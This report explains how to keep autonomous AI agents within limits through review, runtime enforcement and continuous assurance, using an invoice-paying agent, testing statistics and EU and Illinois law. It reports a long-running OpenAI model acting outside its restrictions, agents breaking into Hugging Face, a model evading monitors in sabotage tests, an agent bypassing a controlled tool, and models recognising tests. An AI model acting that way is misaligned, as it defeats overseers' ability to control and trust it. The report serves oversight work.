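# Point-in-time review, runtime enforcement and continuous assurance for autonomous AI agents

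## Agents, sessions and the three approaches to control

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses a sequence of actions and carries them out through other programs. Agents write and run code, answer customers, search databases and, in some companies, make payments. Some work for days at a time. Many keep notes that affect what they do later. Owners also change their agents while they are in use, for example by installing a newer model or connecting another tool.

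Owners have three broad approaches to keeping an agent within limits. In a point-in-time review, people examine the agent in a stated configuration on a stated date and issue a finding or an approval. With runtime enforcement, a program checks each action the agent proposes and can stop or alter it before it takes effect. Continuous assurance means supporting stated claims about the agent with evidence, and renewing that evidence as the agent and its surroundings change. Whether one approach can replace another depends a good deal on how agents run.

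### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company puts an agent to work in its accounts department. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, compares them with the company's orders, keeps notes on each supplier, pays what is due and answers suppliers' emails. It can see some customer data, because many invoices list the customers a supplier delivered to. The company sets two rules. A supplier may receive at most 10,000 euros a week without human approval, and customer data may not leave the company.

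*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions, with a language model determining which actions to take, in what order and how many as it goes. Older office software follows a fixed list of steps. The accounts agent, however, might check the order database before paying one invoice and email the supplier before paying the next, and it might handle the same invoice differently a second time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) describes agents by their capabilities for perception, planning, memory and execution. For the accounts agent, these are reading the invoice, working out what to do about it, keeping notes and sending the money.

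A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to make a payment. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, that names a tool (the payment function) and supplies an input (the supplier, the account number and the amount). The surrounding software passes this request to the bank's interface and returns the bank's answer as text, which the model processes before generating the next step. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reduces every tool to this form, in which a name and an input go in and a string of text comes out. Database queries and emails work the same way.

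The software around the model is called the harness. It supplies the model's instructions, gives it access to memory and tools, and runs the loop of request and answer. The harness affects behaviour enough that, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example of how an agent's behaviour depends on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to the harness. When they put a later model, Opus 4.5, into the same harness, it did not have this habit, and the resets were unnecessary.

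Each run leaves a trajectory, which is the ordered record of what the agent did, including the model's output, the tool calls and their results. It is also called a transcript, trace or execution path. Kaptein and colleagues report seeing paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. A trajectory can differ from what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its transcript by stating that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, the accounts agent could email a supplier to say that the money is on its way after the bank has declined the payment.

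Both of the company's rules concern trajectories more than single actions. Two payments of 4,000 euros to the same supplier in one week are allowed, but a third breaks the limit. Kaptein and colleagues give a similar example with data. A database read is harmless alone, but it may be a leak if an email to an outside address follows, and nobody can tell by inspecting either step separately.

### What is left when a session ends

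A session is one continuous run of an agent. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long jobs do not fit into it. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic wrote that long-running agents must therefore work in discrete sessions and that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". (Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* instead uses "session" for the permanent log of events, which a restarted harness can use to pick up where a crashed one stopped. That log is closer to a trajectory.) If the accounts agent runs a new session every morning, the weekly payment limit applies across several sessions, none of which covers the whole week.

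The new session starts blank only as far as the model is concerned. A good deal survives around it.

Notes and files persist between sessions because the harness stores them. Agents can write text to files for later sessions or replace a long history with a summary, and Anthropic has used structured files to hand work from one coding session to the next. A summary may omit details that a later step needs, since it is hard to know in advance which ones will matter. False notes are also a risk. If Monday's invoice contains a forged change of bank details and the agent writes the new account number into its notes, it starts Thursday's session with that number and may never see the original invoice. The Singapore Consensus advises developers to validate new information before it enters long-term memory and to keep checkpoints so they can roll the memory back.

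Credentials are the keys and tokens that let the agent into the bank and the database, and they often stay valid after the run that used them. The Singapore Consensus notes that an agent may outlive the user session that authorised it, and says organisations need to settle whether its credentials then expire, transfer or require fresh authorisation. An attacker who obtains an agent's tokens can start new sessions, so Anthropic's managed service keeps the tokens in a vault that the model's code cannot reach. A separate program fetches them when a tool call needs them.

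Queued jobs are actions that the agent has ordered and other software will carry out later, such as a payment scheduled for Friday. Permission for a job can lapse while it waits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives an example from trading. An agent gets clearance for an order under version 41 of its authority, and the order is queued. New evidence then leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. A program that treats everything in the queue as already approved will still place the old order.

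Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) simulated the same problem with approvals and payments in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*. In their scripted replay of 42 cases, later events invalidated 15 approvals. A comparison system missed these because it was designed never to recheck an approval. Their proposed system, which checks again at dispatch, held 14 of the affected actions and compensated for one that had already gone through. The replay illustrates how a second check works when the rules and order of events are fixed in advance, but it doesn't measure how often real approvals become invalid. Two of the four authors are affiliated with a vendor of such controls.

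Finally, an agent's effects in the world remain after the session ends. Money stays with the supplier that received it, and an email stays in the recipient's inbox. Deleting the agent reverses neither, and may not even end the agent's activity. The Singapore Consensus lists the safe retirement of agents as a topic for future work, including how to revoke their credentials and terminate their background tasks.

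### Control, monitoring and assurance

People who write about agents use "control", "monitoring" and "assurance" almost interchangeably, but a company can expect different things from each. A control changes what happens, monitoring records what happens, and assurance justifies confidence in a claim.

The standard definition of a control is wider than this. The *Control* entry in the glossary of ERA, the European Union's railway agency, reproduces the definition from ISO 31000, the international risk-management standard, under which a control is any measure that maintains or modifies risk. A written procedure or a locked door would count. The standard also notes that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. A spending limit that the agent can get around by splitting a payment between two supplier records is still a control in this sense, though a poor one.

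The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *monitoring* as continual checking or observing to identify change from required or expected performance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also written for NIST, defines it more broadly, as any type of measurement once a system is at least partly in working use. The paper sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. For the accounts agent, the share of invoices it matches to the right order would fall under functionality, and the number of payments above the weekly limit under compliance. Neither figure stops a payment by itself, so someone has to look at it and act.

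NIST uses the ISO/IEC 15026-1 definition of assurance, "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". According to a note to the definition, these grounds come from techniques that generate credible evidence. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a paper on evaluating and governing agents, describes assurance more briefly as validating whether the controls actually worked.

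The weekly limit shows how the three differ. A payment gateway that refuses anything over the limit is a control, and a complete log of payments is monitoring. The company could have both, and the finance director still would not know whether some supplier received 14,000 euros last week, because the gateway may have a fault and nobody may have read the log. To find out, she needs a comparison of the log with the bank's own statements, a test of the gateway, and some reason to think the agent has no other route to the bank. These give her grounds for confidence in a claim, or for doubting it if the statements show a payment that is missing from the log.

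Published terms do not always follow these distinctions. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), which sets out a method for turning written requirements into working controls, includes performance monitoring and incident review in its "assurance layer". Bhadane and colleagues call their system a "runtime assurance layer", but it is a control because it holds payments back. The Singapore Consensus uses "runtime assurance" for the principle that an agent's accumulated state and actions keep satisfying the properties that evaluators validated. Its definition also includes the power to enforce corrections, so the term covers both assurance and control. It is therefore safer to classify a system by its function than by its name.

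### The three approaches applied to the accounts agent

Four questions separate the approaches: when each one operates, what it examines, what it produces, and whether it can stop an action.

| | Point-in-time review | Runtime enforcement | Continuous assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it operate? | At a stated date, often before release or after a large change | Each time the agent proposes a governed action, before the action takes effect | Throughout the agent's use, on a schedule and after relevant changes |
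| What does it examine? | The agent in a stated configuration: model, harness, tools, permissions | One proposed action, together with stored facts about earlier ones | Claims about the agent, and whether the evidence for them still fits |
| What does it produce? | A finding or an approval | A decision to allow, refuse, alter or send to a human | A maintained claim, or a notice that the claim has lost its support |
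| Can it stop an action? | It can keep the agent out of use; it does not step in while the agent runs | Yes, if the action passes through the checking program | Only through a person or a checking program that responds to the result |

**Point-in-time review.** In March, before the accounts agent goes live, reviewers run it on a few hundred test invoices, some with forged bank details and some with hidden instructions to email a customer list. The reviewers record whether the agent asks for approval when a supplier's weekly total passes 10,000 euros, check which credentials it holds, and write a report that names the model, the harness and the tools they tested. The company's management then approves the agent or sends it back. The Singapore Consensus names its principle for this stage validated deployment, and calls for release criteria that match the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of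 its work and the range of things it can do. The approval covers the agent as it was in March and may no longer apply after later changes.

**Runtime enforcement.** On a Wednesday in May, the agent requests a payment of 4,000 euros to a supplier that has received 7,000 since Monday. A program between the harness and the bank adds the two amounts to get 11,000 and holds the payment until a manager approves or rejects it. An hour later the agent drafts an email to an outside address after reading customer records, and the program blocks it. Both checks rely on policies, which are machine-readable rules about permitted actions. The component that applies them is called an enforcement point, and every governed action must pass through it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* usually places it where the harness passes tool calls to other software, because a program can still inspect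 an action there before it has outside effects. The manager's approval is also part of runtime enforcement. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as a step that the enforcing system calls for, and the policy determines when to ask and what the manager sees.

**Continuous assurance.** The company states in writing that no supplier receives more than 10,000 euros in a week without human approval. The assurance team lists the evidence for this claim, and the conditions under which each item counts, in a structured argument called an assurance case. The March tests count for the model that the reviewers tested. The payment log counts as long as every payment goes through the gateway. Each night a program compares the log with the bank's statements, and when the company installs a new model the team runs the tests again. If the new results are late or bad, the claim is no longer supported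 and the agent's owner is told. The owner might then require approval for every payment until the evidence is back in order. Shajari's design automatically reduces or restores the agent's permissions as the evidence changes, up to a limit its owner has set. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a recurring process that collects evidence on whether an agent is still ready for use and reports any problem to the person responsible. Its checks cover such things as whether the agent can still reach its sources and call its tools, so an accounts agent could pass them all in a week when it overpaid a supplier.

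## What a review at one date establishes

A point-in-time review finds that in configuration C, under test conditions D, at date t, the agent did or did not do certain things. For the accounts agent, C covers the model and its version, the harness, the tools, the credentials and any notes the agent already had when the tests began. D covers the test invoices, the simulated bank behind the payment tool and the staff who answered emails as suppliers. The date t is a week in March. The reviewers know only that this version respected the weekly limit on those invoices in that week, which is a narrower claim than "the agent respects the weekly limit".

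Management, however, wants to use the finding to decide whether the agent may pay real suppliers in May. This assumes that C is still in place, that D resembled real work and that nothing relevant has changed since t.

These assumptions were often reasonable in older branches of engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety cases (assurance cases whose claim is about safety) work in aerospace, rail and nuclear power. Engineers build to a precise specification, the same input gives the same output, and the justification for a validated system mostly stands until the next design change or certification cycle. AI applications often lack that stability. Many depend on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, the owner cannot assume that C stays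 fixed after certification. The accounts department's agent could change between March and May even if the department changed nothing.

### Forms of review

Reviews differ mainly in what they assess, and a pre-deployment evaluation assesses behaviour. Evaluators give the agent prepared tasks and score the outcomes, as the company's reviewers did in March. Rao and colleagues consider these evaluations valuable, but note that most take place in controlled settings without the variety of real use. They cite studies in which even very rigorously tested models performed differently in real settings than their tests had suggested, and reports that some models can detect when they are being evaluated.

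In certification, an outside body compares a product or an organisation with a published standard and issues a certificate for a set term. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if no outsider has ever tested its agents.

A security audit examines controls. The best-known example among software suppliers is the SOC 2 report, which an independent accountant writes using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether, at a single date, the supplier has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six to twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout.

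Suppose the accounts department rents its payment gateway from a supplier. A Type 1 report dated 31 March could confirm that the gateway has a rule to hold payments over the limit. For a Type 2 report on April to September, the auditor would also sample payments over the limit and check each one for a manager's approval. The Type 2 report is better evidence because it covers what the control did as well as its design. But it covers only April to September, so a customer who reads it in December learns nothing from it about October and November.

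An internal approval board reads the evaluators' results, the audit reports and the business case, then decides whether to release the agent, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a lower payment limit for the first month. The board usually measures nothing itself, so its decision to approve can be no more reliable than the findings it receives.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the reviewers run the agent n times in the March tests and see no failures. How high could its true failure rate still be?

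Call the probability of failure on any one run p. If the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean series becomes, and the usual convention is to find the value of p at which its probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

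After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day could still average up to 10 failures a day within that bound.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 10,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 in ten days |

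The bound is an upper limit on the agent's failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may be zero. An agent that failed once in every thousand tasks would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so the tests rule out such an agent with only about 95% confidence. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or 16 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a year at the same volume, the reviewers would need roughly 11 million runs without a failure.

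These figures are for the favourable case, in which the runs are independent and the reviewers sampled them from the conditions of use. Both assumptions are hard to meet with an agent.

The test runs may not be independent. Reviewers often produce a large test set by varying a smaller one. If the 3,000 invoices are 30 versions each of 100 originals, and the agent treats all versions of an original alike, the reviewers have in effect run 100 tests and the bound is 3%. The agent's memory can also link the runs. An agent that keeps notes as it works through all 3,000 invoices may record a supplier's correct account number early on and therefore get every later invoice from that supplier right. Those runs succeed or fail together. Wiping the notes before each run would make the runs independent, but the reviewers would then be testing an agent without notes, which nobody intends to use.

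The conditions of use are even harder to reproduce in a test. Staff who write test invoices tend to write tidy ones, whereas real suppliers send photographs of crumpled paper. If one supplier's unusual format defeats the agent and the test set contains nothing like it, the bound does not cover those failures. Fraud is a worse problem because fraudsters do not pick invoices at random. Someone who finds a forgery that works can send it again every week, and a failure rate averaged over honest invoices does little to predict how often it will succeed.

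The number n should also count only the runs that test the claim. If only 30 of the test invoices carried forged bank details, then n is 30 for the claim that the agent catches forgeries, and the bound is about 10%. For the weekly limit, one run is a whole week of payments to one supplier, across several sessions. Three thousand invoices might make up 150 such weeks, and the total might approach the limit in only 50 of them. For that rule, n would be 50 and the bound would be 6%.

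Finally, the bound depends on accurate scoring. If the reviewers' checking program detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles. No version of the calculation accounts for how serious each failure is, so ten misfiled invoices a day count the same as ten payments a day to a thief.

More testing helps slowly, because each further decimal place requires ten times as many runs. Three days of live work would supply 30,000 tasks under exactly the right conditions, but someone would have to check the outcomes, for example by sampling live behaviour, and by then failures would cost real money.

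### What reviewers can settle before release

The rule of three applies to behaviour that reviewers can learn about only by testing. They can inspect much of what makes the accounts agent safe or unsafe directly. A reviewer who reads the gateway's code can see that it adds up payments by supplier record, so a supplier with two records gets two limits. Test runs would never reveal this if no test supplier had two records. The reviewer can also check a list of the agent's credentials to see whether it holds a second key to the bank that bypasses the gateway. These findings also come from a single date, but they hold until someone edits the code or issues a new key, and the company can track both.

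Reviewers can also check whether the company has assigned people to handle a payment that the gateway holds on a Friday evening, to authorize higher limits, and to receive the supplier's announcements of new model versions. If the company can't name these people in March, it probably won't find them quickly during an incident. Reviewers can also check whether the company has documented configuration C in detail, because without that record nobody can tell in May whether the agent is still the one that passed.

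A review can also show whether a control is worth having. A program will enforce a weekly limit of 10,000 euros per supplier even if that figure is too high. If most suppliers bill about 300 euros a month, a fraudster could take more than 9,000 euros a week through each forged supplier record without exceeding the limit. A reviewer can spot this before the agent has paid anyone by comparing the limit with last year's invoices.

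Reviewers work with a simulated bank, so they can try attacks that no one would try with real money. Management can also keep the agent out of use altogether if the grounds for release are too weak, without knowing which payment would have gone wrong. An enforcement point can refuse a particular payment, but it can't assess whether the company should have built the agent differently. A board with a launch date to meet may still approve the agent on the basis of a thin report, so it matters whether the reviewers are independent of the owner. Recent laws differ on this point.

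### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These are AI in products that already have their own safety laws (Annex I) and AI in certain sensitive fields, such as biometrics, education and employment (Annex III). The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover them, so the ordinary rules apply.

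An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk. Suppose the company later has it filter job applications as well. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) considers a very similar case, in which a company builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system, and concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. As the provider of the agent, the company would have to make sure that it goes through a conformity assessment. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a research organisation whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and some members gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.

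The Act's point-in-time review is the conformity assessment. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 3* defines this as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter. According to the Commission's *Article 43*, providers in every Annex III field except biometrics assess their own systems, through a procedure called internal control. In biometrics, an outside assessor, called a notified body, must take part unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the equivalent common specifications. Products under Annex I follow the procedures of their own safety laws. The company with the recruiting agent would therefore assess its own system, although the Commission has the power to bring notified bodies into the other Annex III fields later.

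An assessment does not cover every later version of the system. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new assessment, whether the owner plans to sell it or keep using it. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, covers a change after release that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples, and treats the result as a new AI system. It exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them at the start.

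It is less clear whether the definition covers the changes that owners of agents make most often. CERRE gives the example of a retailer whose system ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge current staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, that is likely to be a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings, which may shift the risks without changing the code or the training data. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer one that significantly changes the system's accuracy. Whether this requires a new assessment depends on whether the first one anticipated the change, so providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw the first assessment.

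A hospital example in the same paper shows how a change to one system can affect another. One system scores patients' risk before surgery and feeds its scores to two others, one that advises on anaesthesia and one that raises alarms on the ward. The vendor recalibrates the scoring system on newer patient data, within a plan it declared beforehand. Taken alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. Yet the ward alarm now receives scores outside the range on which its makers validated it, and it may perform worse although its own software has not changed. In the terms used for the accounts agent, the alarm's C is unchanged, but real conditions have moved away from D. An agent that relies on other companies' tools faces the same risk.

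CERRE finds the rules weakest where a vendor adds planning and tool use to a general assistant. The assistant might then take on work in a high-risk field, such as recruitment, even though no one deployed it for that purpose. The test for substantial modification compares a system with an assessed baseline, and general-purpose systems usually have no such baseline.

### Duties that continue after the assessment

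The Act also applies between assessments. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the organisation that uses the system. Because these logs are one way to find out that a new review is due, the dated review partly depends on them.

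The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can evaluate its "continuous compliance" with the requirements of the original assessment. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which would include the hospital's ward alarm. The Commission's *Recital 155* explains that providers should be able to learn from experience and correct problems in time. Providers must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation that demonstrates compliance to authorities and notified bodies, so they plan their monitoring while preparing for the assessment.

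This comes close to the continuous assurance in the accounts example, since the provider keeps collecting evidence to support its claim of compliance. It is looser because Article 72 does not specify how often the provider must renew that evidence, and requires only that monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the fields in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which include the classification of high-risk systems and the duty to keep logs. Articles 43 and 72 are outside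 those sections, but they concern systems classified under Section 1 and requirements set in Section 2, so they can have little practical effect before the same dates. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template for providers.

Systems already in use get more time. If the company puts its recruiting agent into service in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could be long for ordinary machinery but may be short for agents, because they change often. However, a new model version could raise the same doubts here as it does under Article 43.

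### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has taken a different approach with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The act applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, and places heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

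These large developers must hire an independent third party to audit them every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI but do not require such an audit. Unlike most Annex III providers in Europe, a large developer in Illinois therefore cannot rely only on its own review.

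The audit is, in the statute's words, "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor examines whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and assesses the internal controls it uses to do so. One obligation is to follow a published framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework might pass. As with a SOC 2 report, the finding concerns an organisation's controls more than the behaviour of any model.

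Other duties apply between annual audits. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, so they disclose important changes without waiting for the next audit. Large developers must review their framework at least once a year and, according to Skadden, publish any material modification and their reasons for it within 30 days. The legislature's summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists a duty to report critical safety incidents.

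The Illinois audit would have little direct effect on the company with the accounts agent. If the company's model comes from a large frontier developer, an auditor will examine that developer each year from 2028, but the audit does not cover the company's own harness, payment tool, credentials or weekly limit.

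## Why a review falls behind an agent that keeps acting

The accounts agent passed its review in March and has paid suppliers ever since. By September the finance director may wonder how much the March finding is still worth. The case for "not much" rests on five premises:

1. The agent changes after the review, through a new model, prompt or tool, or through its own notes and learned skills.
2. Its surroundings change even when the agent does not.
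3. Harm can lie in a sequence of actions that are each acceptable, and there are too many sequences to test.
4. Tests differ from real use, and some models can tell them apart.
5. These changes come faster than reviews.

A sound finding goes out of date as the agent and its surroundings change, and a new review can update it. But repeating the same review more often would not fix a finding that was incomplete from the start, either because the tests never included the harmful sequences of actions or because the agent behaved differently when it recognised a test.

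### The agent changes

Shajari lists the parts of an agent that can change while it is in use, including the model, the prompt (its standing instructions), the tools, the memory, learned skills, helper agents and the harness. The company controls some of these changes, such as when a new tool is connected. Others happen through ordinary work. The accounts agent adds to its notes with each invoice, so by the end of its first day it differs slightly from the agent the reviewers tested.

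Some research systems change much more. Shajari describes Continual Harness, which lets an agent rewrite its own prompt, skills and memory as it works, and Harness-Zero, which moves behaviour that depended on a special harness into the model itself. The agent can keep the same name and credentials throughout, so an identity check would not detect these changes. Agents that run code raise a similar problem. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own small function for sending email and so bypasses the email tool the company controls, though they add that most agents in business use cannot run code that freely.

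The best objection to this premise is that most changes make no difference. A note that a supplier closes in August, for example, does not undermine anything the reviewers found. Shajari's design allows for this by separating changes that might affect what the agent should be allowed to do from the smaller group that turn out to affect it. But a person or program has to make that judgement each time, which is difficult because a forged account number in a notes file looks as harmless as a holiday date.

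*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, used automated graders to track 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The conversations came from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. The rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more during the life of one release than from one release to the next. A change of model mattered more only for the kinds that varied most. A version number is therefore a weak guide to whether behaviour has stayed the same. The cause of the variation is unclear, because OpenAI updated the models' instructions and made other adjustments during each release, and the mix of user requests may have shifted too.

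### The surroundings change

Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose owner has approved it to trade alone, based on assumptions about price swings, the ease of finding buyers and the quality of market data. A severe disruption can make those assumptions false while the model, strategy, tools and credentials stay the same. The accounts agent could have the same problem if the company bought a subsidiary whose suppliers bill in another currency, or if a fraudster worked out which forgeries get through.

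However, an agent's surroundings may change slowly enough for old evidence to stay largely useful. Williams and colleagues used two sets of earlier conversations to predict how often three models would misbehave in live use. Predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and those from WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024, by a factor of 2.44. Part of that difference may come from who contributed to WildChat rather than its age. The WildChat predictions still showed roughly which failures were common and which were rare.

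That is reassuring for a chatbot, but less so for an agent that fraudsters are trying to deceive. An error factor of two or three, averaged over ordinary requests, is weak evidence about a change that someone causes on purpose.

### Acceptable steps, harmful sequence

The weekly payment limit shows how three acceptable payments can add up to a breach. Harm can also come from how agents interact. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank where one agent advises clients, another trades, and a rule keeps information about confidential deals from the trading side. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then gives the trading agent a task. The trading agent's answer may contain information related to the deal, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the confidential data. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself, so reviewers who test them one at a time would pass both.

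The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps can follow 10^20 sequences, even without counting differences in what it writes in each request. At a million tests a second, running them all would take about three million years.

Reviewers can bound an agent's failure rate without running every possible sequence of actions. If the runs are independent and come from real working conditions, the rule of three gives the same bound for a given number of failure-free runs, whether the agent has a hundred possible sequences or 10^20. Reviewers can also settle some properties without any runs, by reading the gateway's code.

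So the huge number is weaker evidence than it seems. The premise holds in a narrower form: a sample reveals little about sequences that are rare, that an attacker sets up deliberately, or that run longer than any of the tests. OpenAI ran into the last of these problems in 2026.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes a general-purpose model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company allowed limited internal use of the model and monitored that use.

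OpenAI then observed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes acted outside OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI says its safeguards fell short for two reasons. Evaluations built for shorter tasks could miss behaviour that emerged only after long effort. Many controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together produced an outcome that nobody would have approved.

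The company paused access to the model and changed four things:

- **Evaluations.** Staff turned the observed failures into new adversarial tests. OpenAI reports that models which improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use.
- **Training.** OpenAI had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the model to retain them, and says the model then stayed within its user's wishes for longer.
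- **Monitoring.** A new monitor follows the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.
- **User control.** Users gained better ways to inspect long sessions, see what the model had done and follow the monitor's interventions.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, now with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI describes everything they missed as low in severity. It then restored limited internal access. By the July account, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The first version deliberately interrupted users more than necessary, and OpenAI has been tuning it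 since.

This is the developer's own account, and the replay is weak evidence. OpenAI did not publish the number of situations, the share of actions caught before and after, or the rate of false alarms. Some of the improvement could be due to chance, because a replayed model does not always attempt the same thing twice, and in some runs nothing may have gone wrong. The replay used situations that OpenAI already knew about, so it does not show how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI's general lesson, that testing must go together with limited release and monitoring, fits its existing practice of releasing models in stages.

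One well-described case is enough, though, to show that the problem occurs. OpenAI had great expertise and full access to its own model, but its usual tests missed serious failures that appeared when the model was used. Even if those tests were simply too short, OpenAI learned what to put in its current, better tests from the model's use.

OpenAI's later steps combined review and monitoring. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over the summer, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to tighten isolation and monitoring, and held back larger training runs for longer. In September, its *Safety overview* (2026) for the GPT-6 Astra model reported that new models must now pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and that the company monitors full trajectories. The overview also reported that Astra sometimes evaded monitors when testers instructed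 it to during certain sabotage tasks, which is a reason for caution about relying on them.

### Tests that look like tests

A test invoice can differ from a real one in ways that affect only the model's behaviour. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test overstates how safe the model is. A test can also understate safety, because a model may take risks in a simulation if it believes that nothing there has consequences.

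Newer models recognise tests more reliably. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts to 12 models, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on how well a model would recognise tests unprompted.

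Williams and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they asked GPT-5.2 to label trajectories. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the trajectories from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It mostly picked up on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a name typical of coding tests.

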